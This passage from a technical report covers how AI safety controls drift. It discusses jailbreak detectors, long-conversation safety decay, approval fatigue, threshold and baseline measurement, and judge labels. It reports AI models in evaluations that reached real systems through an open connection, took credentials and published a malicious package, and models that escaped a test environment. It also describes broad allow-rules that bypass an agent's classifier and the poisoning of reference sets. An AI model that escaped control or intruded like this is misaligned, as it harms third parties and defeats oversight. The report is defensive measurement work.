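| One week | Weekly, own labels | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| One week | Monthly, own labels | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| One week | Every two months, own labels | 95.5% | 96.3% |
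| One week | Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, every detector that began with one week of labels and then retrained on its own predictions did worse than one that was never retrained. Piet and colleagues ran these variants only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. The table also compares detectors at equal false-positive rates, which a company could achieve only by resetting the threshold using prompts it knew to be harmless.

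Self-training failed against unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods that generate text to add to a harmful request. Among the attacks that obtained a harmful reply, the detector caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG.

They therefore built a second system that tests what a prompt does. If a reply looks harmful, the system replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others in turn, and flags the prompt if the replies cover at least five kinds of harm. It caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks. On the ordinary jailbreaks, it was less accurate than the self-trained detector.

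### Long conversations

Long conversations can weaken both a classifier and the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that parts of ChatGPT's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. The post, which followed cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, gives no failure rates.

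*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, found a similar decline. The median safety score of the tested models fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Models specialised in medicine scored below 4 by the third turn. The decline can come from the longer context or from later questions that press harder, and comparing the turns does not separate these causes.

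*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) notes that existing safety tests usually cover three to ten turns. Its experiments with much longer conversations found that safety on the first turn did not reliably predict later behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites studies in which models gave in to sustained pressure from users and in which attacks spread over several turns beat defences that had stopped single-turn attacks.

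A classifier that judges each message separately can also miss harm that develops over several messages. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes mental-health conversations in which a chatbot's repeated comfort gradually makes the user dependent on it, though each reply may look kind and harmless on its own. A control that reads the whole conversation can have trouble with its length, as Google DeepMind's probes did.

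If a developer tests a safeguard only on short conversations, any weakness in long ones is present from the first day. It turns into drift when users start having longer conversations. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in short conversations and 60% in long ones. If long conversations produce 10% of the harmful requests, the model refuses 87% overall. If that share grows to 40%, the overall rate falls to 78%, although the model's behaviour at any given length has not changed.

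OpenAI later reported that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. This is OpenAI's own figure, and its meaning depends on how the company defined and tested reliability. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates for recognising risk that emerges over time.

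Long-running agents create a similar gap between tests and use. OpenAI gave a small group of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. It paused access, wrote new evaluations based on that behaviour, and restored access after strengthening the model and its safeguards.

### Suppliers that change a control

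A vendor may replace a customer's control without being asked, by changing a default setting. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Users who had pinned another setting kept it, and enterprise customers could still choose. An organisation whose safety approval specified a human click would need a new baseline even if auto mode's classifier were better, because its existing measurements were taken on a different control.

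An update that improves a classifier on average can also introduce new misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic dangerous actions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is a clear gain for most customers, but a customer whose main risk is in that 2% now has a weaker control.

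Test results for a supplier's control can go out of date within weeks. Anthropic commissioned a comparison with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. The test used prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. Codex's automatic reviewer let 5.83% of the attacks succeed. When Anthropic published the result on 7 August, it noted in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer the week before, which could change the figure.

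A supplier may also change only the threshold. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI reported that some content had escaped blocking because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. Lowering a threshold affects the error rates in the same way as raising every score, so anyone relying on the earlier rates would see the control block more than expected, as if it had failed closed.

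New releases can redefine the harm categories too. Suppose an application shows a crisis hotline whenever a classifier returns category 10 (self-harm). If the next release adds a category earlier in the list, self-harm becomes category 11 and the application stops showing the hotline for it, even if the new classifier recognises self-harm better.

A changed definition is harder to notice than a changed number. Zhang and Ren count eating disorders as self-harm. If a supplier moved them out of that category, it could still truthfully report high recall for self-harm, but a customer that needed to detect both would no longer meet its requirement.

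Some controls rely on a supplier less visibly. Piet and colleagues report that their system for testing a prompt's effects "does not drift", because its performance stayed constant over ten months of changing jailbreaks. But the system uses OpenAI's moderation service to decide whether a reply is harmful, and another OpenAI model to separate the jailbreak from the request. An update to either could change what the system catches, and they did not test that risk.

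### Exceptions and routes around a control

An exception can disable a control for some traffic while the control still works on the rest. Always-allow rules in Claude Code are one example. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created such a rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allowed any shell command. Many more allowed any command that runs Python or a similar language, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

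A user may add a broad rule that approves commands automatically to get through one tedious task, then leave it in place for months. Each rule seems reasonable when the user creates it, but together they let more and more commands run without review. The approval prompts that still appear look the same as before.

These broad rules would also have undermined auto mode because, as Anthropic explains, they would have kept the commands most capable of causing damage from ever reaching the classifier. Auto mode therefore ignores rules it identifies as too broad, although Anthropic concedes that any list of them will be incomplete. The rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

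A code change can have the same effect as an exception. Suppose engineers add a file-upload feature to the example assistant and forget to connect it to the prompt classifier. If a fifth of harmful prompts now arrive in uploaded files, the system catches 59% of all harmful prompts instead of 74%. The classifier still catches 74% of the harmful prompts it receives, so a test that sends prompts directly to it would miss the problem. To detect it, the team would have to send test prompts through the upload feature.

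### Internet access in Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a control that failed open without anyone noticing. Anthropic was testing whether its models could break into practice computers and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside partner, provided the environment, which should have had no internet connection. The models were told in their instructions that it had none, but the connection was open.

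Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. In one case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

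Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and describes no earlier period when the isolation worked. On that account, the control was wrong from the start, so it did not drift. The same incident would be drift if the environment had once passed an isolation test and somebody had later changed its configuration. Anthropic says that checking every internet path before the evaluations began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

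A record without incidents is also poor evidence that a control works. In almost all of the reviewed runs, the models had an open connection but did not use it to break into real systems, so the absence of harm in those runs did not show whether the isolation worked.

Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability. Unlike OpenAI's models, which had to defeat the isolation, Anthropic's models found a path that was already open.

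### People who approve an agent's actions

A human approval step can drift even when the software doesn't change. Anthropic describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, named it as a core vulnerability in submissions to the US government. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers causing this fatigue deliberately.

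The reported approval rate in Claude Code rose from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post to 97%, but the increase is weak evidence of fatigue. Anthropic does not say whether it calculated the two figures the same way. Allow-rules remove many routine requests and should leave a less routine mix, so a rise would be slightly surprising if users had stayed equally careful. But better models may also propose fewer actions that deserve rejection.

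Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. The comparison shows that many people read and answer an agent's proposals when asked about the whole task. It does not measure attention to danger, since users may reject a plan merely because it is inconvenient or badly designed.

The study with paid testers described in the first section gives more direct evidence. Testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and that rate did not fall in longer sessions.

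The decline from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compared different people rather than following individuals as they tired. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. Even the early rate was very low, which suggests that fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. The approval step would have failed a 70% recall requirement, for example, before anyone grew tired.

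A change in another control can make the reviewers' task harder. If a classifier that selects actions for human review fails closed, it sends reviewers more harmless requests, and they may then miss more of the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with one guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day and another that sends 500, and argues that the second can produce the worse outcome because every routine request uses some of the reviewer's limited attention. The paper reached this result by applying a model of a tiring reviewer to real scored actions, so it shows what fatigue could do but does not measure how quickly people tire.

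The same work found that reviewers often disagree about what is risky. Their agreement on 125 actions had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The measured recall of a human review step can therefore change when a different person takes over, even if both reviewers are fully alert.

### Fatigue or earned trust

People may also review less because they have learned when review is useful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

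Anthropic interprets the change as a shift in how experienced users supervise the agent. Instead of approving every step in advance, they watch it work and step in when something goes wrong. Results from Anthropic's own staff are consistent with users trusting the agent more because it performs better. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

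The reasons for interruptions give less support to the idea that users are watching for danger. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about stopping a harmful action. However, Claude assigned the reasons, and the list doesn't account for about a third of interruptions, so some of those may have been safety interventions.

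The two groups of users may also differ in more than experience. The study included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it ended in early 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions was an exceptionally heavy user. These users might have preferred automatic approval from the start. The study also covers only one company's products.

Actions that cannot be undone still need approval beforehand, because a user may interrupt the agent too late to prevent them. A user can stop an agent halfway through a poor code change and restore the old version, but cannot recall an email the agent has sent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents on its public API were irreversible, so frequent approval seems wasteful for most actions.

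Increasing automatic approval also removes less protection if human review was already weak. Suppose dangerous commands occur equally often in all sessions, and reviewers catch 13.6% of them, as the paid testers did. If automatic approval grows from 20% to 40% of sessions, the number caught per 100 dangerous commands falls from about 11 to 8. With reviewers who catch 80%, it would fall from 64 to 48.

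Interviews suggest that reviewers sometimes choose to trust the AI and sometimes stop paying attention without noticing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), some participants said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Others realised only later that they had stopped thinking about what they were approving. Some kept prompting the agent and approving its actions but checked only whether the final result worked, so frequent interaction did not show that they were supervising it well.

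Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gave similarly mixed accounts. One paid less attention as the permission requests became familiar. Another considered close supervision self-defeating because the user ends up maintaining the AI instead of benefiting from it. Familiarity is a reasonable basis for approving the hundredth harmless request, but it doesn't protect against a dangerous request that looks similar. Planted dangerous commands can distinguish well-founded trust from inattention, since a user with well-founded trust should still reject them.

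## Recording the baseline

A baseline of only two error rates is not enough to recognise drift. If recall appears to have fallen from 74% to 70%, the team needs to know how many items each figure is based on, whether the items and labels were the same, and what else in the system has changed. myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.4*, a copy of a monitoring item from NIST's framework for managing AI risk, advises organisations to document how measurements in production differ from those made before deployment.

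### What the record contains

The table shows a possible record for the hypothetical prompt classifier. In addition to its overall requirement, the company now requires a recall of at least 60% in each harm category. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far a result could plausibly be from the true rate because the test items are a random sample.

| Entry | Record |
| --- | --- |
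| Requirement | Recall of at least 70% overall and 60% in each category; false-positive rate of at most 2% |
| Threshold | 2.326 on the classifier's score scale |
| Overall recall | 740 of 1,000 harmful prompts, 74% (71–77%) |
| Recall by category | Weapons: 205 of 250, 82% (77–87%). Fraud: 333 of 450, 74% (70–78%). Self-harm: 202 of 300, 67% (62–73%) |
| False-positive rate | 50 of 5,000 harmless prompts, 1.0% (0.7–1.3%) |
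| Versions | Classifier 3.2 and assistant model 8.1, each with a file hash; prompt template 14; harm policy 5; file-upload tool 2.0; software packages and hardware |
| Reference sets | 1,000 harmful prompts; 5,000 harmless prompts that set the threshold; 5,000 other harmless prompts that test it; the classifier's score for every prompt |
| Labels | Two people label each prompt independently, and a policy expert settles disagreements |
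| Traffic profile | 1,000,000 prompts a day, about 0.1% harmful and 1.07% flagged; shares by harm category, language, length and input route |
| Events that void the baseline | A new version of anything listed above; a changed threshold or policy; a new input route or exception; a flag rate outside 0.9–1.3% for a week; a leak of the reference sets |

When an event voids the baseline, the recorded figures may no longer describe the control, so the team has to score the reference sets again before relying on those figures. The event alone does not prove that the control has drifted.

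Overall recall depends on the mix of harmful traffic as well as on the classifier. If self-harm prompts grew from 30% to 60% of harmful traffic and the other categories shrank in proportion, overall recall would fall from 74% to 71%, even though the classifier caught the same share of each category as before. The team could explain that fall only if it had recorded recall for each category and the mix of harmful traffic.

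A version name is often too vague to identify a model, because a supplier can change the files behind it. Shire and Kim identified every model in their study by a hash, a code that refers to one exact set of files. In three of the nine updates in their second phase, the text that reached the model changed along with its weights. One of these updates added a default block of instructions to every prompt. A record that listed the model but omitted the prompt template would not show that change.

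The baseline should also record the hardware, at least so that the team can rule it out later as a cause of drift. When Shire and Kim ran the same model on a different type of graphics processor, its internal states changed slightly at 16 of 17 layers, but the probe's false-positive rate moved by no more than 0.3% of its value. Even in their careful study, some of the stored data for four of the 18 results, including the jump from 1.01% to 15.12%, had no direct record of the machine that produced it.

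Software can avoid such gaps by writing the record automatically. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates each day how often users see content that breaks a policy. Every run stores the sampled items, their labels, and the versions of the prompt, policy and model that produced the labels. An engineer who wants to explain an unexpected change can search these records instead of starting a new study.

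### How many harmful items a test needs

The margin of error for a measured recall *p* on *n* harmful items is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

A recall of 90% has a margin of about 4 percentage points when measured on 200 items and about 2 points on 1,000. The example classifier's recall of 74% would have a margin of 6 points on 200 items. The interval would run from 68% to 80%, so the test could not show that the classifier meets its 70% minimum.

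Only harmful items count towards the sample size for recall. Sandoval and Topcu tested repaired controls on blocks of 300 labelled items, some safe and some harmful, and required recall to stay within five points of its earlier value. The standard error of recall on these blocks was three to seven points, so a repair could pass or fail by chance alone.

Detecting a change takes more planning than measuring a rate. Suppose a team wants to notice a fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.85. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of detecting a real fall of that size. The corresponding values from the bell curve are 1.645 and 0.842. If the team compares the new measurement with a fixed standard of 0.90, it needs:

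*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05)² ≈ 250 harmful items

If it compares two independent samples, one from approval and one from today, it needs:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 540 harmful items in each sample

The number is higher because the old measurement now has a sampling error of its own.

Scoring the same items again usually reduces the number. Some items are hard for any version of the control and others are easy, and with two separate samples, one may happen to contain more hard items. In a paired test, both measurements use the same items, so this difference disappears. Only the items whose verdict changed provide evidence. If *lost* is the share of items that the control used to catch and now misses, and *gained* is the share it used to miss and now catches, the team needs:

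*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (*lost* + *gained* − 0.05²) / 0.05²

| Lost | Gained | Fall in recall | Items needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0% | 5 points | about 120 |
| 7% | 2% | 5 points | about 220 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | about 365 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | 5 points | about 540 |

The last row shows that pairing saves nothing if the old and new verdicts are unrelated. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the paired and unpaired tests on 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard, and the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items. Two versions of the same control probably agree more often than two different models do, which would increase the saving.

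Kotawala also warns that common sample-size calculators make it easy to underestimate the number of items needed. A user may multiply the result for two independent samples by one minus the correlation between the paired verdicts. Several calculators already leave out a factor of two in that result, so the answer is half of what it should be. In Kotawala's example, which compares rates of 65% and 60%, this shortcut gives 515 items instead of 1,028.

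Controls that use a language model to reach a verdict have another source of error, because the model may answer differently when it sees the same item again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation between runs is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs per item lets a test of the same size detect smaller changes. The baseline should then include the number of runs and the model's sampling settings. A probe usually needs only one run, since it gives essentially the same score each time.

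### Why a 1% threshold is fragile

A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 harmless items depends almost entirely on about ten scores. The relative error of a count is roughly one divided by its square root, so the 1% rate has a relative error of about 32%. With 5,000 items, the threshold depends on about fifty scores, and the error falls to 14%.

The example classifier should raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, but with an error of 32%, the true number could easily be 7,000 or 13,000. With 5,000 items, the range narrows to about 8,600 to 11,400. Shire and Kim's measurements agree with this arithmetic. When they raised the target from 1% to 5%, which puts five times as many scores above the threshold, the spread across their redrawn samples fell to between 36% and 45% of its former size. The square-root rule predicts about 44%.

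The example company cannot test the threshold on the items used to set it, because it chose the threshold to flag 1% of them. It therefore keeps another 5,000 harmless prompts for the test. The false-positive rate measured on these prompts has its own relative error of 14%, so the company can notice if the rate doubles but not if it rises from 1.0% to 1.2%.

Near-duplicates make a set effectively smaller. If twenty of the fifty highest scores belong to variants of one prompt, they provide little more information than a single score. If variants of the same prompt are in both harmless sets, the test will look more reassuring than it should. In their second phase, Shire and Kim grouped near-duplicates and kept each group within one set.

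### Finding harmful items in live traffic

A random sample of live traffic is the most representative source of test items, but harmful prompts are rare. If 0.1% of prompts are harmful, a team would have to label about a million to collect the 1,000 harmful prompts used in the example record.

Labelling errors make the problem worse. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller who wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items produces about as many false positives as true positives. Suppose such a labeller also finds 90% of the harmful prompts in the example's daily traffic. The labeller marks 900 harmful prompts and 999 harmless ones as harmful. If the labeller's errors are unrelated to the classifier's, the classifier flags 666 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones, so its recall appears to be 36% when it is 74%. A second review of everything the labeller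 marks as harmful would remove most of this error and would take little work, since it covers fewer than 2,000 prompts.

A team can label fewer items by sampling more heavily where harm is likely and correcting for the uneven sampling. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes dividing content into bands by a classifier's score and labelling a random sample from each band. The combined estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier saves fewer labels. Pinterest gives each item a sampling probability based on its views and a risk score. For three policies, this raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4. If the number of labels needed fell by the same factors, the 250,000 labels would drop to between about 22,000 and 42,000.

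The example classifier passes 989,270 prompts a day, of which 260 are harmful, or about one in 3,800. Under the bell curves assumed earlier, 210 of these score less than one standard deviation below the threshold. That band contains about 82,500 prompts, so a reviewer who samples from it finds about one harmful prompt in every 390. The other 50 are spread over more than 900,000 lower-scoring prompts. The team still has to sample some of these, because harmful prompts disguised in a new way could score that low.

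Sampling high-risk items too heavily can make the estimate less precise. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, the strongest preference for high-risk items produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as a moderate preference did, because a few items that were unlikely to be sampled dominated the estimate.

### Choosing and protecting reference items

Public test sets cost little and let a company compare its control with others, but a control's developers may have trained on them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, had an accuracy of 91.0% on the public prompts but 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts.

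With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, so chance cannot explain a 57-point gap. Young suspects leakage but does not demonstrate it, and the new prompts may be harder, since more than half present a harmful request as research or business. The public set also had 600 harmless prompts and the new set only 10, so a classifier that rarely flags anything would be less accurate on the new set even if its training data included neither.

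*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. One detector had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data, but a score of zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The paper treats JailbreakBench as unseen because the detector predates it, while Young counts prompts from it as public. Whether a set has leaked therefore depends on the control's training date, so a baseline should include that date and the date each public item appeared.

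A simple search can miss test items that have leaked into training data. Before fine-tuning a model on one safety dataset, Shire and Kim removed 7,598 training examples whose prompts matched their test items. They later found that the longest training run still contained 763 test items, in parts of the conversations that the search had not covered. A company can also leak its own private items if engineers add the reference prompts that a classifier missed to its training data. Those prompts can then no longer measure how the classifier handles unfamiliar harm.

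Private sets tend to be small because their items are expensive. Shire and Kim used 47 to 99 held-out harmful prompts for each of three categories, as a stand-in for a set that only the company would know. At a recall of 74%, sets of that size have margins of error of about 9 to 13 percentage points, so they can detect a collapse in one category but not a slow decline. Private sets protect only the categories they cover, and only while attackers do not know the prompts.

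Keeping the stored prompts secret is not enough if an attacker can write to the store. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who replaced ten of 1,000 stored harmless prompts with harmful ones that the probe scored very highly. A threshold that flags 1% of this poisoned set flags those ten and sits above the scores of all the genuine harmless prompts. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold on the poisoned set, the probe caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts, yet its false-positive rate would look excellent. A company can guard against this by restricting who may change the sets, storing a hash of each version, and having a second person approve additions.

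The company must also keep the prompts, because it needs to run them through a new model to compare its scores with the old ones. If privacy rules require it to delete user prompts after a certain time, it can ask people to write replacements, though these may differ from real ones.

A fixed set of prompts allows paired tests, but it gradually stops resembling current traffic. A team that re-scored only the first month's prompts would have missed the decline of Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector, since neither the detector nor those prompts had changed.

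A team can keep the fixed set and add a dated batch of recent items at regular intervals. It should score both with the same version of the control. If recall is 74% on the old set and 68% on the new batch, the difference comes from the items, because the control is the same. The control may nevertheless fail its 70% requirement on current attacks. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which human reviews of live conversations supply new items for several tiers of reference sets.

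### Labels from people and labels from models

The quality of a reference set depends on its labels. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) uses policy experts to label its main reference set and settle disputes. Experts give the most reliable labels but cost the most and have limited time, so a larger and more representative set usually needs other labellers. A language model that applies the written policy, often called a judge, is much cheaper. Dobi and colleagues report that their model labeller reduced operational costs more than tenfold. They first check each labeller against the majority vote of three people, then keep sending a random sample of its work to human reviewers.

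A judge's ordinary errors can be as large as the drift that a team wants to detect. Sandoval and Topcu's judge agreed with human labels on about 92% of items in one dataset and 93% in the other. If the team stores the judge's labels and reuses them in every test, many of these errors affect the baseline and the later measurement equally, so they matter less to the comparison. Stored labels also protect a fixed set from later changes in the judge, but the risk returns when the team labels new items.

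Suppose the old judge labels 1,000 prompts harmful, and the example classifier catches 740 of them. A new, more lenient judge labels 100 borderline prompts from that set harmless, including 30 that the classifier caught. The classifier now catches 710 of 900 harmful prompts, so its recall appears to rise from 74% to 79%, although the classifier has not changed.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how much a judge's scores can shift, using two datasets of rated answers and summaries. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average score on eight of nine criteria by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the original model but giving it a stricter prompt lowered the average on eight of the nine by 0.04 to 0.23. These were ratings of quality, so the shifts could be larger or smaller for safety labels.

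Li's remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with stored human labels that the current judge re-scores at regular intervals. Neither the items nor the labels change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. The set has to be fairly large. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 live items, Li's method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in 7% of runs. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five live items, it detected the switch in all runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. If the company changes its policy, people have to label the anchors again because the stored labels reflect the old policy.

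A second model is a poor substitute for human anchors. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that model judges can agree with one another while moving away from human judgment. Giving a judge the new policy may not solve the problem. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found them generally unlikely to change their verdicts when a definition of safety differed from their built-in one. A company that adds eating disorders to its self-harm policy, for example, should have people check a sample of the revised labels before it measures recall against them.

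### A baseline for human approval

A company can measure a human approval step even though it has no threshold or file hash. It can measure recall by planting dangerous requests among the real ones, as Anthropic's research vendor did with paid testers. It can measure false rejections by planting harmless requests or by asking a second person to review a sample of the rejected requests. The company must ensure that a planted request does nothing if a reviewer approves it.

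A company with 20 reviewers that plants one dangerous request per reviewer each week needs about three months to collect 250 results. Planting requests more often would speed this up, but reviewers might learn to expect them and become more careful than usual. Anthropic's study avoided this by showing each tester only one dangerous command, so it needed more than 1,000 testers for a margin of about two points.

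The record should describe the test conditions, including the number of requests per hour, what the reviewer sees on screen and how the reviewer was trained. It should also give recall separately for the start and end of a session, since the paid testers caught fewer of the planted commands late in a session. If a classifier's verdict appears beside each request, reviewers may simply follow it. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* describes a precaution for labeling conversations that also suits a test of approvals. The first reviewer decides without seeing the model's verdict, and a second reviewer sees both judgments only if they differ.

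Decision times are a useful addition to the baseline because every real request produces one. If the median falls from eight seconds to two, reviewers may have stopped reading, or they may have become faster with practice. Decision times alone are not enough to tell which happened, so a sharp change in them is a reason to plant more test cases, as is a change of staff.

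## Checking a control after a known update

A company that knows about an update in advance can test its controls before the new model reaches users. It holds the release, runs the stored baseline items through the new model, and applies the old control at its old threshold. It then compares the results with the baseline and decides whether to release the update, repair the control first, or keep the old model.

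The team should not change the control during this test. If engineers also retrain a probe or move its threshold, they can't tell how much of any difference in results came from the update. The team should also run the stored prompts with the template and default instructions the model will use in service, since an update can change those too.

*Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that follows a similar procedure for new versions of text classifiers. The tool stores a fixed test set with a hash and runs every version on it. In a preliminary test of three successive updates, it flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of which were serious enough to block a release.

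Stored items are easier to reuse for some controls than for others. A probe gives each old prompt a new score, and the old label still applies. A classifier that reads replies takes more work, because the new model writes new replies to the stored prompts and someone has to label them. To test a permission rule, the team has to rerun stored tasks with the updated agent and see which commands the rule stops.

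The decision depends on the requirement as well as the baseline. Suppose the example company also runs a probe, with the same requirement and baseline figures as its prompt classifier. At approval, the probe flagged 50 of 5,000 harmless test prompts. If it flags 70 on the new model, the false-positive rate rises to 1.4%, still within the 2% limit. If it flags 133, the rate is 2.7%, and the company has to repair the probe before the release, perhaps by resetting its threshold. The company should also hold the release if recall falls below the required minimum, overall or in any harm category.

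### Ranking and counting

A team can re-score its labelled prompts after the update and compare the AUROC with its earlier value. Shire and Kim's rule, built from Duan's criteria, raises an alarm if the AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. The rule needs stored harmful and harmless prompts but no new labels. It misses any update that moves both groups' scores together. The AUROC is still worth calculating because a large fall means the probe separates the two groups less well, which a new threshold cannot correct.

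A high AUROC does not guarantee good recall either. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 on two benchmarks. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, they detected only 64% and 72% of the relevant cases.

The simplest way to check the false-positive rate is to count how many stored harmless prompts score at or above the old threshold. This requires no harmful prompts, but when the rate is low, the count is as noisy as the threshold itself because both depend on only a few scores.

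A very small set of harmless cases cannot establish that a monitor's false-alarm rate is low. On one benchmark, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold. The monitor raised no false alarms, but the paper did not count that as a success. With no alarms in 23 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence.

The team should also count errors in the unit that matters in service, which may be the whole task rather than the single step. A monitor may have many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. If it has a 1% false-positive rate per step and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless 20-step tasks.

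The check must use the threshold that is in use, because results at one threshold may not hold at another. In Shire and Kim's main results, five of the 11 probes that failed open or closed at a 1% target stayed within the limits at a 5% target.

### Estimating the rate from all the scores

The estimated-rate check uses every harmless score instead of only the few near the threshold. It treats the scores as a bell curve and calculates how much of the curve lies above the threshold before and after the update:

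estimated ratio = *Q*((*T* − *m*₁) / *s*₁) / *Q*((*T* − *m*₀) / *s*₀)

Here *T* is the old threshold, *m*₀ and *s*₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the stored harmless scores before the update, and *m*₁ and *s*₁ are the same quantities afterward. *Q*(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. Shire and Kim average the ratio over five versions of each probe and raise an alarm if the average is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

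Suppose the probe's harmless scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at approval, with a threshold of 2.326. An update raises the mean to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 1.1. The threshold is now (2.326 − 0.2) / 1.1 = 1.93 standard deviations above the mean, and 2.7% of the curve lies beyond it. That share was 1% at approval, so the estimated ratio is 2.7 and the check raises an alarm.

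The table adds two other hypothetical updates. Its last column anticipates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, explained below.

| Update | New mean | New standard deviation | Estimated false-positive rate | Ratio | Largest gap between old and new curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.7% | 2.7 | 0.084 |
| B | −0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 1.1 | 0.084 |
| C | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3% | 0.3 | 0.16 |

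Update B lowers the scores and spreads them out, and the two effects almost cancel at the threshold. Update C makes the probe fail open.

A few unusual prompts affect the estimate less than they affect a direct count, because the mean and standard deviation depend on all the prompts. Shire and Kim predicted that with only 200 stored prompts, the estimate would separate damaging updates from harmless ones better than the count would, and their results confirmed this.

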